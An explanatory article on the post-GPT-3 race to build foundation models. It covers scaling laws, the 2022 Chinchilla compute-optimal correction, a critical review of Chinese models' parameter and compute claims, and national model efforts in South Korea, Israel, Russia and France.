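# The race to build foundation models after GPT-3: the United States, China and national programmes elsewhere

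## What GPT-3 showed in 2020

The American company OpenAI built GPT-3, a large language model, which is a program that generates text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The largest earlier model of the same type had 17 billion. Eleven months later, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reported a Chinese model with 207 billion parameters. In May 2021 the South Korean search company Naver unveiled HyperCLOVA, which had 204 billion, according to Daum's *Naver unveils first 'hyperscale' AI platform*.

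Researchers now call such systems foundation models. Developers train them on broad data, and the same developers or others then adapt them to many tasks. The competition to build them soon drew in governments as well as companies. Some governments back or endorse domestic efforts to build or adapt large models, which are called national model programmes here. What OpenAI published in 2020, and what it held back, helps explain why so many organisations joined in and why they first measured themselves by parameter count.

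### Training and few-shot use

A GPT-style model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To train it, developers feed it existing text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Software then works back through the network to calculate how each parameter affected the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. For GPT-3, OpenAI repeated this over about 300 billion tokens, in batches that grew to 3.2 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 rounds of adjustment. Because nobody has to label the text by hand, the training material can include a large part of the public web.

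GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, but was more than a hundred times larger. Brown and colleagues wanted to test whether size would change how people could use the model.

Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular job was fine-tuning, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples of the job and training the model further on them. Brown and colleagues instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt, followed by a new case, and let the model continue the text. To get a translation, a user might write several English phrases with their French versions and then one more English phrase. The model's parameters stay fixed. This is called few-shot use, or one-shot with a single example and zero-shot with only an instruction.

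On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned model that also answered from memory had reached 60.5%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% when given several examples, against a previous record of 68.0%. The most suggestive result was perhaps in arithmetic, where GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while a 13-billion-parameter version trained in the same way got less than 10%. Memorisation explains little of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems.

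Other results were poor. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On Natural Questions, a harder factual test than TriviaQA, it scored 29.9%, compared with 36.6% for a fine-tuned model. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. A bug in their filter had let some test questions into the training data. They found that this made little difference to most scores, but they could not retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

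### Compute, and why size looked like something to buy

Developers measure the cost of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. The total is the run's training compute. A rule of thumb gives it with little effort:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find the adjustments takes about four more. For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the same method with a slightly more exact parameter count and got 3.14 × 10²³. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need ten years to do this. In practice many chips share the work, and such a run cost millions of dollars.

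OpenAI had a reason to expect a return on that spending. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted their losses. The loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data or compute grew. These regularities are the scaling laws, and each takes the form of a power law. For parameters, with enough data, it reads

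L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The matching exponent for compute, spent in the best way, is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

Those returns are small, but they were predictable, which mattered more to anyone planning a budget. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. So a laboratory seemed to need chips, text and engineers able to run thousands of chips together, rather than a secret design. With enough money, it could buy most of what it needed.

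"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that "big models may be more important than big data". It calculated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. GPT-3 tested the predictions at far greater scale. Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to the predicted curve across another hundredfold increase in compute, and they credited Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving.

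Kaplan and colleagues warned that they did not know whether a lower loss would always mean better performance on useful tasks. Their equations also contradicted each other at large scale, so the trends had to break down somewhere. They estimated, very roughly, that the conflict would begin at 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), which they called many orders of magnitude away. Only four months later, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

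Companies repeated few of these cautions when they presented their models. NAVER said that HyperCLOVA's 204 billion parameters were "much more" than GPT-3's 175 billion, and that a model with more parameters can process more information and perform more tasks. But the research paper on HyperCLOVA, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), studied a version with 82 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues reported few-shot scores only for PanGu-α's two smaller versions, which had 2.6 and 13 billion.

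### The correction of 2022

In March 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, showed that the advice on spending had been wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and asked which mix of size and data gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They tried three ways of answering. In one they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time. In another they fixed the compute and varied the size. In the last they fitted a formula to all the results:

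L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because language is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If N or D stays small, its term limits how far increasing the other can reduce the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls these two conditions capacity-limited and data-limited.

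All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should rise a little more than threefold. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier result partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments to the model are as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, whatever their length. Losses measured partway through a long run were therefore higher than those a short run would have reached with a schedule set for its length, which skewed the comparison in favour of bigger models.

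By then most of the field had followed the old advice. The table uses the parameter and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues collected, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the rule of six (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
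| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla was trained to test the new rule. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as many tokens, using about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. By contrast, MT-NLG had three times GPT-3's parameters but scored only slightly higher on LAMBADA when given no examples, at 76.6% against 76.2%.

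By the new estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI used. Alternatively, at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computing power would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would also have been cheaper to run, since generating each token involves fewer parameters. Later developers trained small models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, accepting less efficient training in return for lower running costs.

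The ratio is an empirical estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, cites a later finding that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. But the main point has held up, and it changed what a newcomer had to acquire. A large enough cluster of chips was most of what a developer needed under the old rule. The new rule added trillions of tokens of good text, which are probably harder to find in Korean or Chinese than in English.

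Parameter counts also mislead because some models use only part of their network on each token. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them on any given token. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021, which had 1.7 trillion parameters, was a model of this kind. For such models, the rule of six should be applied to the active parameters, those used on each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token takes about as much compute to train as a dense model of 100 billion. Compute does not directly measure what a model can do either, so comparisons between countries often rely on the capability gap, the time between a level of capability first appearing in one group of models and its appearance in another.

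### Who could use it

OpenAI published GPT-3's design, its mix of training data and its test results, but not the trained parameters. From 11 June 2020 it offered the model only through an API, which let customers send text to OpenAI's servers and get the model's output back. OpenAI could restrict or withdraw that access. At first customers had to apply for a private trial, and the service did not cover China.

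OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing it openly. Sales would help pay for research. Few organisations could have afforded to run models of this size themselves. And the company could respond to misuse by cutting a customer off, which it could not do after an open release. In September OpenAI (2020) said it had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API, and announced that it would also license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

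The alternative is to release open weights, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters and run or modify the model on their own machines, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code. An API keeps the parameters private, but users still receive the model's answers, which are useful for training other models. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Brown and colleagues suggested using it to turn GPT-3 into smaller, cheaper models for particular tasks, and noted that no one had yet tried it on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

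GPT-3 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world at its release, and access on these terms served some users badly. Zeng and colleagues said they trained PanGu-α because OpenAI allowed only limited access to GPT-3 and because GPT-3 had learned mainly from English, which made up 92.6% of the words in its training data. Similarly, Naver claimed that HyperCLOVA had learned from 6,500 times more Korean data than GPT-3, VentureBeat reported. Naver also said the model gave South Korea "AI sovereignty", a phrase that has come to mean a country's ability to build, run and govern the AI it relies on without another country's permission.

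## China's first large models, 2020 to 2022

The first Chinese model in the style of GPT-3 came out in December 2020, six months after OpenAI launched its API. It had 2.6 billion parameters, about 1.5% as many as GPT-3. Over the next two years, Chinese universities, companies and state-backed laboratories announced several models with more parameters than GPT-3, including one with ten times as many. The parameter counts overstated how advanced these models were. On the most plausible figures, none of the main models with a published token count took more computing power to train than GPT-3, and only one of them, in the summer of 2022, clearly matched it on English tests.

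*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), by the political scientists Ding and Xiao, is the most useful overview of the period. It covers 26 large models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. Ding and Xiao chose the language and multimodal models they considered most significant, based on parameter count and training compute, and did not claim that the list was complete. (Multimodal models also handle images, sound or video.) For each model they recorded the developers, funding, data, chips, compute, test results, discussion of ethics and conditions of access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and read discussion of the models on WeChat, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and in the press. The study is strong on institutions and motives, but its compute figures are less reliable, and several conflict with the developers'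 own papers.

### From CPM to GLM-130B

Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, released a model called CPM in December 2020. They trained it on 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, using 64 Nvidia V100 chips for two weeks, and made the parameters public (Zhang, Han and colleagues, *CPM*, 2020). They tested it on Chinese tasks such as sorting news headlines, filling in missing idioms and replying to social media posts. Without any worked examples, CPM chose the right idiom from ten options 68.5% of the time. It was much weaker at judging whether one sentence followed from another, scoring 44.2% on a test where always answering "neutral" would have scored about 37%. On one reading test it gave the exact reference answer less than 4% of the time, partly because it tended to write long, repetitive sentences.

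CPM became part of a BAAI project called Wu Dao. Wu Dao 1.0 was a set of separate models. Besides CPM, Ding and Xiao list WenLan and Wen Hui. WenLan, a one-billion-parameter model for matching images with text, was trained by Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 128 Nvidia A100s. Wen Hui, an 11.3-billion-parameter language model, was trained by Tsinghua, BAAI and others on 64 V100s and tested on SuperGLUE, an English benchmark. BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 in the summer of 2021 and publicized a figure of 1.75 trillion parameters. Wu Dao 2.0 was also a series, which included a successor to CPM, an image generator called CogView that was trained on 512 V100s, and M6, a multimodal model by Alibaba and Tsinghua. BAAI claimed records for the series on nine international benchmarks. Ding and Xiao do not list the 1.75-trillion-parameter model itself or any chips used to train it.

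In April 2021, Huawei presented PanGu-α with Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, Peking University and the company Recurrent AI. The team trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors, using Huawei's MindSpore software, and moved half the chips to other experiments midway through the run. The smallest PanGu-α model beat CPM, which was the same size, on 14 of 16 Chinese tasks when both were given worked examples. For the full-size model, the team reported only sample texts and perplexity, a measure derived from the loss (lower is better). Its perplexity was 15.6, compared with 17.7 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The team judged that roughly 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories were acceptable to a human reader.

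The server maker Inspur followed in October 2021 with Yuan 1.0, which had 245 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained it on 2,128 GPUs, whose manufacturer they did not name (*Yuan 1.0*, 2021). Versions with 13 billion parameters topped two Chinese leaderboards, ZeroCLUE and FewCLUE. The large model beat PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 by a wide margin at answering questions from memory, but it was about twenty times their size. ERNIE 3.0 had 10 billion parameters, and the PanGu-α scores in the comparison match those of its 13-billion-parameter version. In another test, people who read 24 texts could not tell Yuan's writing from human writing, and were right 49% of the time. Most of the readers the researchers interviewed said they had attributed the better text to the human.

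In December 2021 the search company Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab introduced an even larger model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters. It scaled up the design of Baidu's 10-billion-parameter model from *ERNIE 3.0* (2021). Unlike GPT-3, the ERNIE models learn from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related, as well as from plain text. In one training task, the model is given a fact and a matching encyclopedia sentence, and has to restore either the relation missing from the fact or words missing from the sentence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, also trained the model to distinguish original passages from ones that ERNIE 3.0 had written, so that it could rank its own drafts by credibility. They used V100s at Baidu and Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Lab, and reported better results than earlier models on 68 datasets.

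GLM-130B, released in August 2022, was the first of these models to allow a direct comparison with GPT-3. A team from Tsinghua and the start-up Zhipu.AI trained it on equal parts Chinese and English, using 768 A100s (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *GLM-130B*). On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2% without examples in the prompt, against GPT-3's 76.2%. On the MMLU exam questions it scored 44.8%, against 43.9%. On a set of 24 harder tasks, it led GPT-3 by 13.3 points to 4.4 without examples, but the lead narrowed to 15.1 against 13.2 when both models had three.

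Some of that advantage came from the design. GPT-3 reads only from left to right, whereas GLM-130B can use the words on both sides of a gap. When the team switched this off, the model did no better than GPT-3 on LAMBADA and worse on a set of writing tasks. The team had also included instructions for 74 datasets in the training, which probably helped on tests that gave the model no examples. Still, GLM-130B equalled GPT-3 on English-language tests 26 months after OpenAI had described GPT-3. By then, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored far higher than both on MMLU.

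### What the parameter counts hid

Ding and Xiao used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, and concluded partly on that basis that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. The scaling laws support such a proxy only if developers train their models on enough text. Huawei's team, they report, stopped training the largest PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens. By the rule of six, its training compute was

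6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

or about a sixth of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³, although PanGu-α was the larger model. It had read about one token for every five parameters, far fewer even than GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged the problem: the loss was still falling at the end, and they called their models under-trained.

The training settings in the PanGu-α paper do not fit this account. They list 260,000 steps for the largest model, half with batches of 2,048 sequences and half with batches of 1,024, and each sequence was 1,024 tokens long. That comes to about 409 billion tokens, which would have taken more compute than GPT-3. The settings may describe the run as Huawei planned it. Six months later, Inspur's researchers published a compute figure for PanGu-α that implies a little over 40 billion tokens. This agrees with Ding and Xiao, but the two sources may not be independent,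 because Ding and Xiao's text gives the same compute figure. The lower token count is more likely but not certain.

Ding and Xiao also wrote that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3 in compute, but neither of their two examples supports this. One was Yuan 1.0, at 4,095 petaflop/s-days against about 3,650 for GPT-3. Wu and colleagues had reached 4,095 by multiplying parameters and tokens by eight instead of six. The extra two operations come from a memory-saving technique in which the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The hardware does perform these operations, but they add nothing to what the model learns, and the GPT-3 figure excludes them. Without them, Yuan 1.0 used 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 16% less than GPT-3.

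The other example was ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Ding and Xiao's text puts its training compute at 3,634 petaflop/s-days, based on 28 days of training on 2,048 V100s. But the 28 days are an estimate for training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which Sun and colleagues cited to explain how hard it is to train "a huge model like GPT-3". Ding and Xiao's table gives Titan 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a seventh as much, which would correspond to only about 27 billion tokens. Baidu's description of the training settings doesn't include a token count, so this figure can't be checked and Titan's compute remains unknown.

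The compute figure for GLM-130B, by contrast, is too low. Ding and Xiao list 96 A100s, but the Tsinghua team used 96 servers with eight A100s each. Training the model on 400 billion tokens took about as much compute as training GPT-3, nearly seven times the figure in the table.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule of six (FLOP) | Compute in Ding and Xiao's table (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
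| CPM | 2.6 billion | about 63 billion | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 5.0 × 10²² | 5.8 × 10²² |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | unknown | unknown | 4.2 × 10²² |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | not listed |

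The token count for CPM follows from its number of training steps and the size of its batches.

The table omits Wu Dao 2.0 because its count of 1.75 trillion parameters is not comparable with the others. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the model, described it a year later as a mixture of experts with 480 experts. Such a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, whereas GPT-3 uses all of them. If nearly all of Wu Dao's parameters belonged to the experts, each expert would have had about 3.6 billion, and a token that passed through two of them would have used about 7 billion, a small fraction of what GPT-3 uses. The actual figure and the number of training tokens are unknown because no paper clearly describes the model.

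Test scores do not clearly show how these models compared with GPT-3. BAAI claimed records for a series of models built for different tasks, although some English-language coverage described a single system that could do everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. Ding and Xiao write that scores on some benchmarks may not be comparable with GPT-3's, because the testers may have worded their prompts differently. As late as October 2021, Wu and colleagues knew of no mixture-of-experts model that anyone had used without fine-tuning.

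Alibaba went furthest in increasing parameter counts. In October 2021 it announced M6-10T, a model with 10 trillion parameters that it had trained for ten days on 512 V100 GPUs. Sun and colleagues put the theoretical maximum of a V100 at 125 trillion operations a second, so the training run could have used at most 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, for a model with 57 times as many parameters.

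The best evidence against ranking models by size is a comparison of two Chinese models. GLM-130B had half the parameters of ERNIE 3.0 Titan but beat it on all 12 Chinese tests run by GLM-130B's Tsinghua developers. Following Hoffmann and colleagues' result of early 2022, the team tried to train on as many tokens as possible in its 60 days on the cluster. The model's MMLU score was still rising when the 60 days ended.

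Some Chinese developers were already short of computing power in 2021, well over a year before the United States restricted chip exports to China. Alibaba planned to train PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter language model, on 128 A100s for 120 days, but stopped after 35.

### Three state-backed laboratories

China's government had usually paid for research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. Such grants suit a professor with students and a few machines, but they are a poor way to fund a single training run that needs thousands of chips and a large engineering team. Ding and Xiao describe a shift to a "big science" approach, in which three laboratories pooled money, staff and computers from government, universities and companies, and often funded or built the models themselves.

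BAAI was the most prominent. The Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government and Communist Party committee sponsored its creation as a non-profit in November 2018. It drew researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and senior figures from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao considered it China's most ambitious initiative aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence.

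Peng Cheng Lab, founded in March 2018 and backed at the provincial level, mainly contributed computing power. Using it was difficult because Baidu's software had to run on two kinds of chip, and the Ascend chips lost time on the small layers near the end of the network. When the engineers divided the work differently to allow for this, training ran 2.2 times as fast on 22% more chips.

Zhejiang's provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017. The lab worked with Tsinghua, BAAI and Alibaba on BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model that ran on a Chinese-built Sunway supercomputer in April 2022. According to a table by Ding and Xiao, the team trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and the system could handle at most 174 trillion. Elsewhere, Ding and Xiao give 174 trillion as the model's size.

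At least one of the three laboratories is listed as a developer of 11 of the 26 models, and Ding and Xiao reasonably conclude that the Chinese government played a much more prominent part than Western governments did. But Baidu, Alibaba and Inspur also trained large models without the laboratories, and some university groups could not count on state computers. When the Tsinghua group began planning GLM-130B in December 2021, it could not find an organisation that would sponsor such a large project and let the group give the model away. By March 2022 it was adapting its code to borrowed machines with four kinds of processor, including Ascend and Sunway chips. Zhipu.AI, a private company, supplied the A100s at the end of April.

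Pooling people also caused problems. In April 2022 BAAI had to admit to plagiarism in a 200-page survey of large models, which had nearly a hundred authors. More than ten sections contained copied text. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students and given them as little as a week for a whole section.

### Why they built them

OpenAI did not offer its API in China, and Ding and Xiao found that this caused anxiety there about being shut out of a technology advancing elsewhere. In an official 2021 BAAI video, one of the institute's experts warned that if language models became an important strategic resource, restrictions on the API could amount to a "technological blockade". The expert compared developing such models to "an arms race in AI" and said that BAAI had a duty to release models under China's leadership.

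The developers' papers are calmer in tone. Zhang and colleagues said they built CPM because GPT-3 had learned mainly from English and its parameters were not public. Huawei's team gave much the same reasons for PanGu-α, and so did the Tsinghua group behind GLM-130B, which complained that GPT-3 was unavailable to most people in the world. Researchers in many countries could have made the same objections to a closed, English-centred model. Chinese researchers also had some access to GPT-3, and the GLM-130B team obtained some of its GPT-3 scores by querying OpenAI's API. That access was enough for a research comparison, but a company could hardly have based a product on it.

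Chinese text for training was scarce, so developers built their own collections. In early 2021 Huawei's team knew of only three Chinese text collections above 100 gigabytes. The largest two had about 300 gigabytes each, and one of these was open only to selected partners. The team assembled 1.1 terabytes of its own. Inspur started with 866 terabytes of web pages. It had 12 terabytes left after extracting the articles and discarding those not mainly in Chinese, and 4.2 terabytes after filtering for quality. Both companies also screened for "sensitive words"; Huawei's list had 724 and Inspur's had 9,759. BAAI released a collection with 2.3 terabytes of Chinese and 300 gigabytes of English, and the Tsinghua group used part of it for GLM-130B.

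National pride and commercial interest are hard to separate in the companies' statements about chips and software. Huawei's researchers stressed that PanGu-α ran entirely on domestic hardware and software, and Baidu's stressed their use of Ascend chips and Baidu's own software framework, PaddlePaddle. Ding and Xiao note that companies often used such statements to advertise their products. Huawei sells Ascend processors, so PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, was a demonstration for customers as well as a patriotic achievement. By Ding and Xiao's count, however, only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's V100 and A100 remained the most popular choices.

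Prestige mattered too. At its 2021 conference, BAAI compared Wu Dao 2.0 directly with models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. A parameter count suits such comparisons because audiences grasp it immediately and it requires no agreed test.

Laboratories outside China also built models larger than GPT-3, including DeepMind, AI21 Labs and Naver, as did Microsoft, which already had a licence to GPT-3. Baidu had started its ERNIE line of models before GPT-3, and it presented ERNIE 3.0 as a technical improvement on models that learn only from plain text. Ordinary imitation and the need for a model that handled Chinese well are probably enough to explain why Chinese groups built large models at all.

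The fear of a blockade better explains the form the effort took, particularly why state laboratories were willing to supply computers and why engineers went to considerable trouble to get Ascend and Sunway chips working. Even for this, the evidence is thin and consists mostly of public statements by people with funders or customers to impress. Ding and Xiao did not measure how widely developers shared the fear.

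### Ethics and access

Ding and Xiao found that 12 of the 26 projects discussed ethics or governance in a paper or official announcement, although Western observers had often remarked that Chinese papers on large models ignored ethics. The most common topics were bias, misuse and environmental damage. Wu and colleagues showed that Yuan 1.0 would follow whatever opinion a prompt expressed. It wrote that women's social status depended on their fertility when the prompt was about the persistence of patriarchy, and that women were competent to do any job when the prompt was about their growing share of the workforce. Wu and colleagues concluded that such models needed regulation. Alibaba's team, worried about fake news, recommended limiting access to models whose training data went beyond commonly used public datasets.

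Ding and Xiao warned against taking such passages at face value. They counted any project that raised the subject, so a project could qualify with either a sentence about energy use or an experiment on bias. The count still shows that Chinese developers were familiar with the subject by 2022.

Chinese developers differed in how they screened users. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use the four models or platforms that were then open to the public. Inspur and the providers of GLM-130B asked applicants to describe their background and intended use, much as OpenAI had done in 2020. BAAI's Wu Dao platform and Baidu's platform did not screen users this way.

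Zeng, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua nonetheless argued for openness. They said that only governments and large corporations could afford to train such models, that there was no guarantee those organisations would do no harm with them, and that outsiders needed a model's parameters to study its flaws properly. They had chosen 130 billion parameters so that their model would fit on a single server with eight A100s, and then compressed it to run on four RTX 3090s, Nvidia graphics cards sold to gamers, with almost no loss of accuracy.

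## How large models spread to other countries, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 and 2022, developers in South Korea, Israel, Russia and France also built models in the style of GPT-3. Companies led most of this work. Sberbank, which was majority-owned by the Russian state, built the first of the Russian models. The French state supplied the computing power for BLOOM, a multilingual model that hundreds of people in many countries helped build. The largest of these models were about the size of GPT-3, and the smallest had less than a hundredth of its parameters.

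### South Korea and "AI sovereignty"

Naver runs a search engine, blogs, discussion groups and a question-and-answer site, so it had a great deal of Korean text that few others could use. According to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Naver collected 562 billion tokens for HyperCLOVA, nearly half of them from blogs. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training data.

Korean text also needed different preparation. GPT-3 builds its tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and each Korean character takes up three. Korean also attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs. Naver's researchers therefore used software that separates these parts before dividing the text into tokens.

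Naver's researchers tested a version of their model with 82 billion parameters. Given 70 examples, it correctly judged 88.2% of film reviews as positive or negative, close to the 89.7% scored by a much smaller fine-tuned model. It did badly at translating Korean into English, scoring 10.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 40.3 for a dedicated translation model. The researchers suspected that their data contained too little English. They gave no test results for the 204-billion-parameter model that Naver had announced in May 2021.

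Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who had recently co-founded the AI company Anthropic, described Naver's model as one of several cases of nations asserting their own AI capability, alongside models from China, Russia and France. He argued in the newsletter *Import AI 251* that generative models magnify what is in their training data, so "different nations care a lot about how their own culture is represented". He wanted more technical detail before accepting that Naver's model was comparable to GPT-3.

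Clark had read the phrase "AI sovereignty" in a machine translation of Naver's press release. The translation was evidently accurate, because Nako Sung, a Naver executive, later told VentureBeat that a Korean-language AI was "very important for Korea's AI sovereignty". Sung also said the model would make Naver less dependent on other companies' AI services. Naver was using it to correct typing errors in searches, summarise product reviews, write marketing phrases and hold telephone conversations with elderly people living alone. In this early case, national sovereignty was hard to distinguish from Naver's own independence. That independence was only partial, since Naver trained the model on 1,024 Nvidia A100s and based its code on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models.

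When Naver announced HyperCLOVA, VentureBeat reported that some experts saw models of this size as prestige projects that advertised a company's products or showed that existing techniques could scale up.

### Israel and Russia

In August 2021, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters. The company's motives were commercial, and the model worked in English, not Hebrew. AI21 Labs said in *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1* that it wanted to help developers build text applications to rival those of the world's biggest laboratories. By then it had raised about $34.5 million from investors.

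The design of AI21 Labs' model was close to GPT-3's. The company's white paper *Jurassic-1* lists 76 layers, each somewhat wider than GPT-3's 96, and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with GPT-3's 50,000. The company said that using fewer, wider layers made the model more efficient to run. Its co-chief executive told VentureBeat, for the article *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, that the company trained the model on more than 800 GPUs over "many months", using a public cloud service.

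Getting access to AI21's model was easier than getting access to GPT-3. Clark reported in *Import AI 262* that sign-up was automated, with no waiting list, although AI21 capped how much text a customer could generate and approved large applications by hand. Clark also noted that the company had published little about making the model safe or controllable.

Sberbank, or Sber, used the name ruGPT-3 for its Russian-language models. The largest one described in *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) has 760 million parameters. Sber's researchers trained it on 128 V100s for 16 days and released it under a licence that allows almost any use. Training took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of six, roughly 1/860 of GPT-3's compute. According to *Sber GPT-3* (2021), Sber put ruGPT-3 into its voice assistants to make conversation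 more natural.

Russia's interest in AI predated GPT-3. In *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer*, bne IntelliNews reported that Sber had built its first Christofari supercomputer with Nvidia. It also reported plans for AI partnerships between the state and private companies under the Ministry of Economic Development.

Yandex, Russia's leading search company, built a much larger model, YaLM 100B, with 100 billion parameters. It trained the model on 300 billion tokens, using 800 A100 GPUs for 65 days. Analytics India Magazine reported that about three quarters of the text was Russian. Yandex made the parameters public in June 2022, when it had lost its chief executive and sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine threatened its business. The company said no larger GPT-like model was available under a licence permitting commercial use, according to The Hindu's *Russia's Yandex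 opens public access to AI large language model*.

### France, from PAGnol to BLOOM

LightOn, a French company, built PAGnol with researchers from the École Normale Supérieure and the public research institute Inria. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2, and was the largest French language model of its kind when Launay, Tommasone and colleagues (2021) described it in *PAGnol*. They trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government.

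They also measured a scaling law for French. With compute C and a constant k, the loss followed

L = (k / C)^0.036

The exponent for English was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11% in English, compared with 8% in French. Matching the English improvement in French would take about 24 times the compute. Launay and colleagues suggested that French is harder to model because it has more complex word forms and longer sentences. But they fitted the curve to a few small models, and their data, code and hardware differed from OpenAI's, so the result is weak evidence that the language itself explains the gap.

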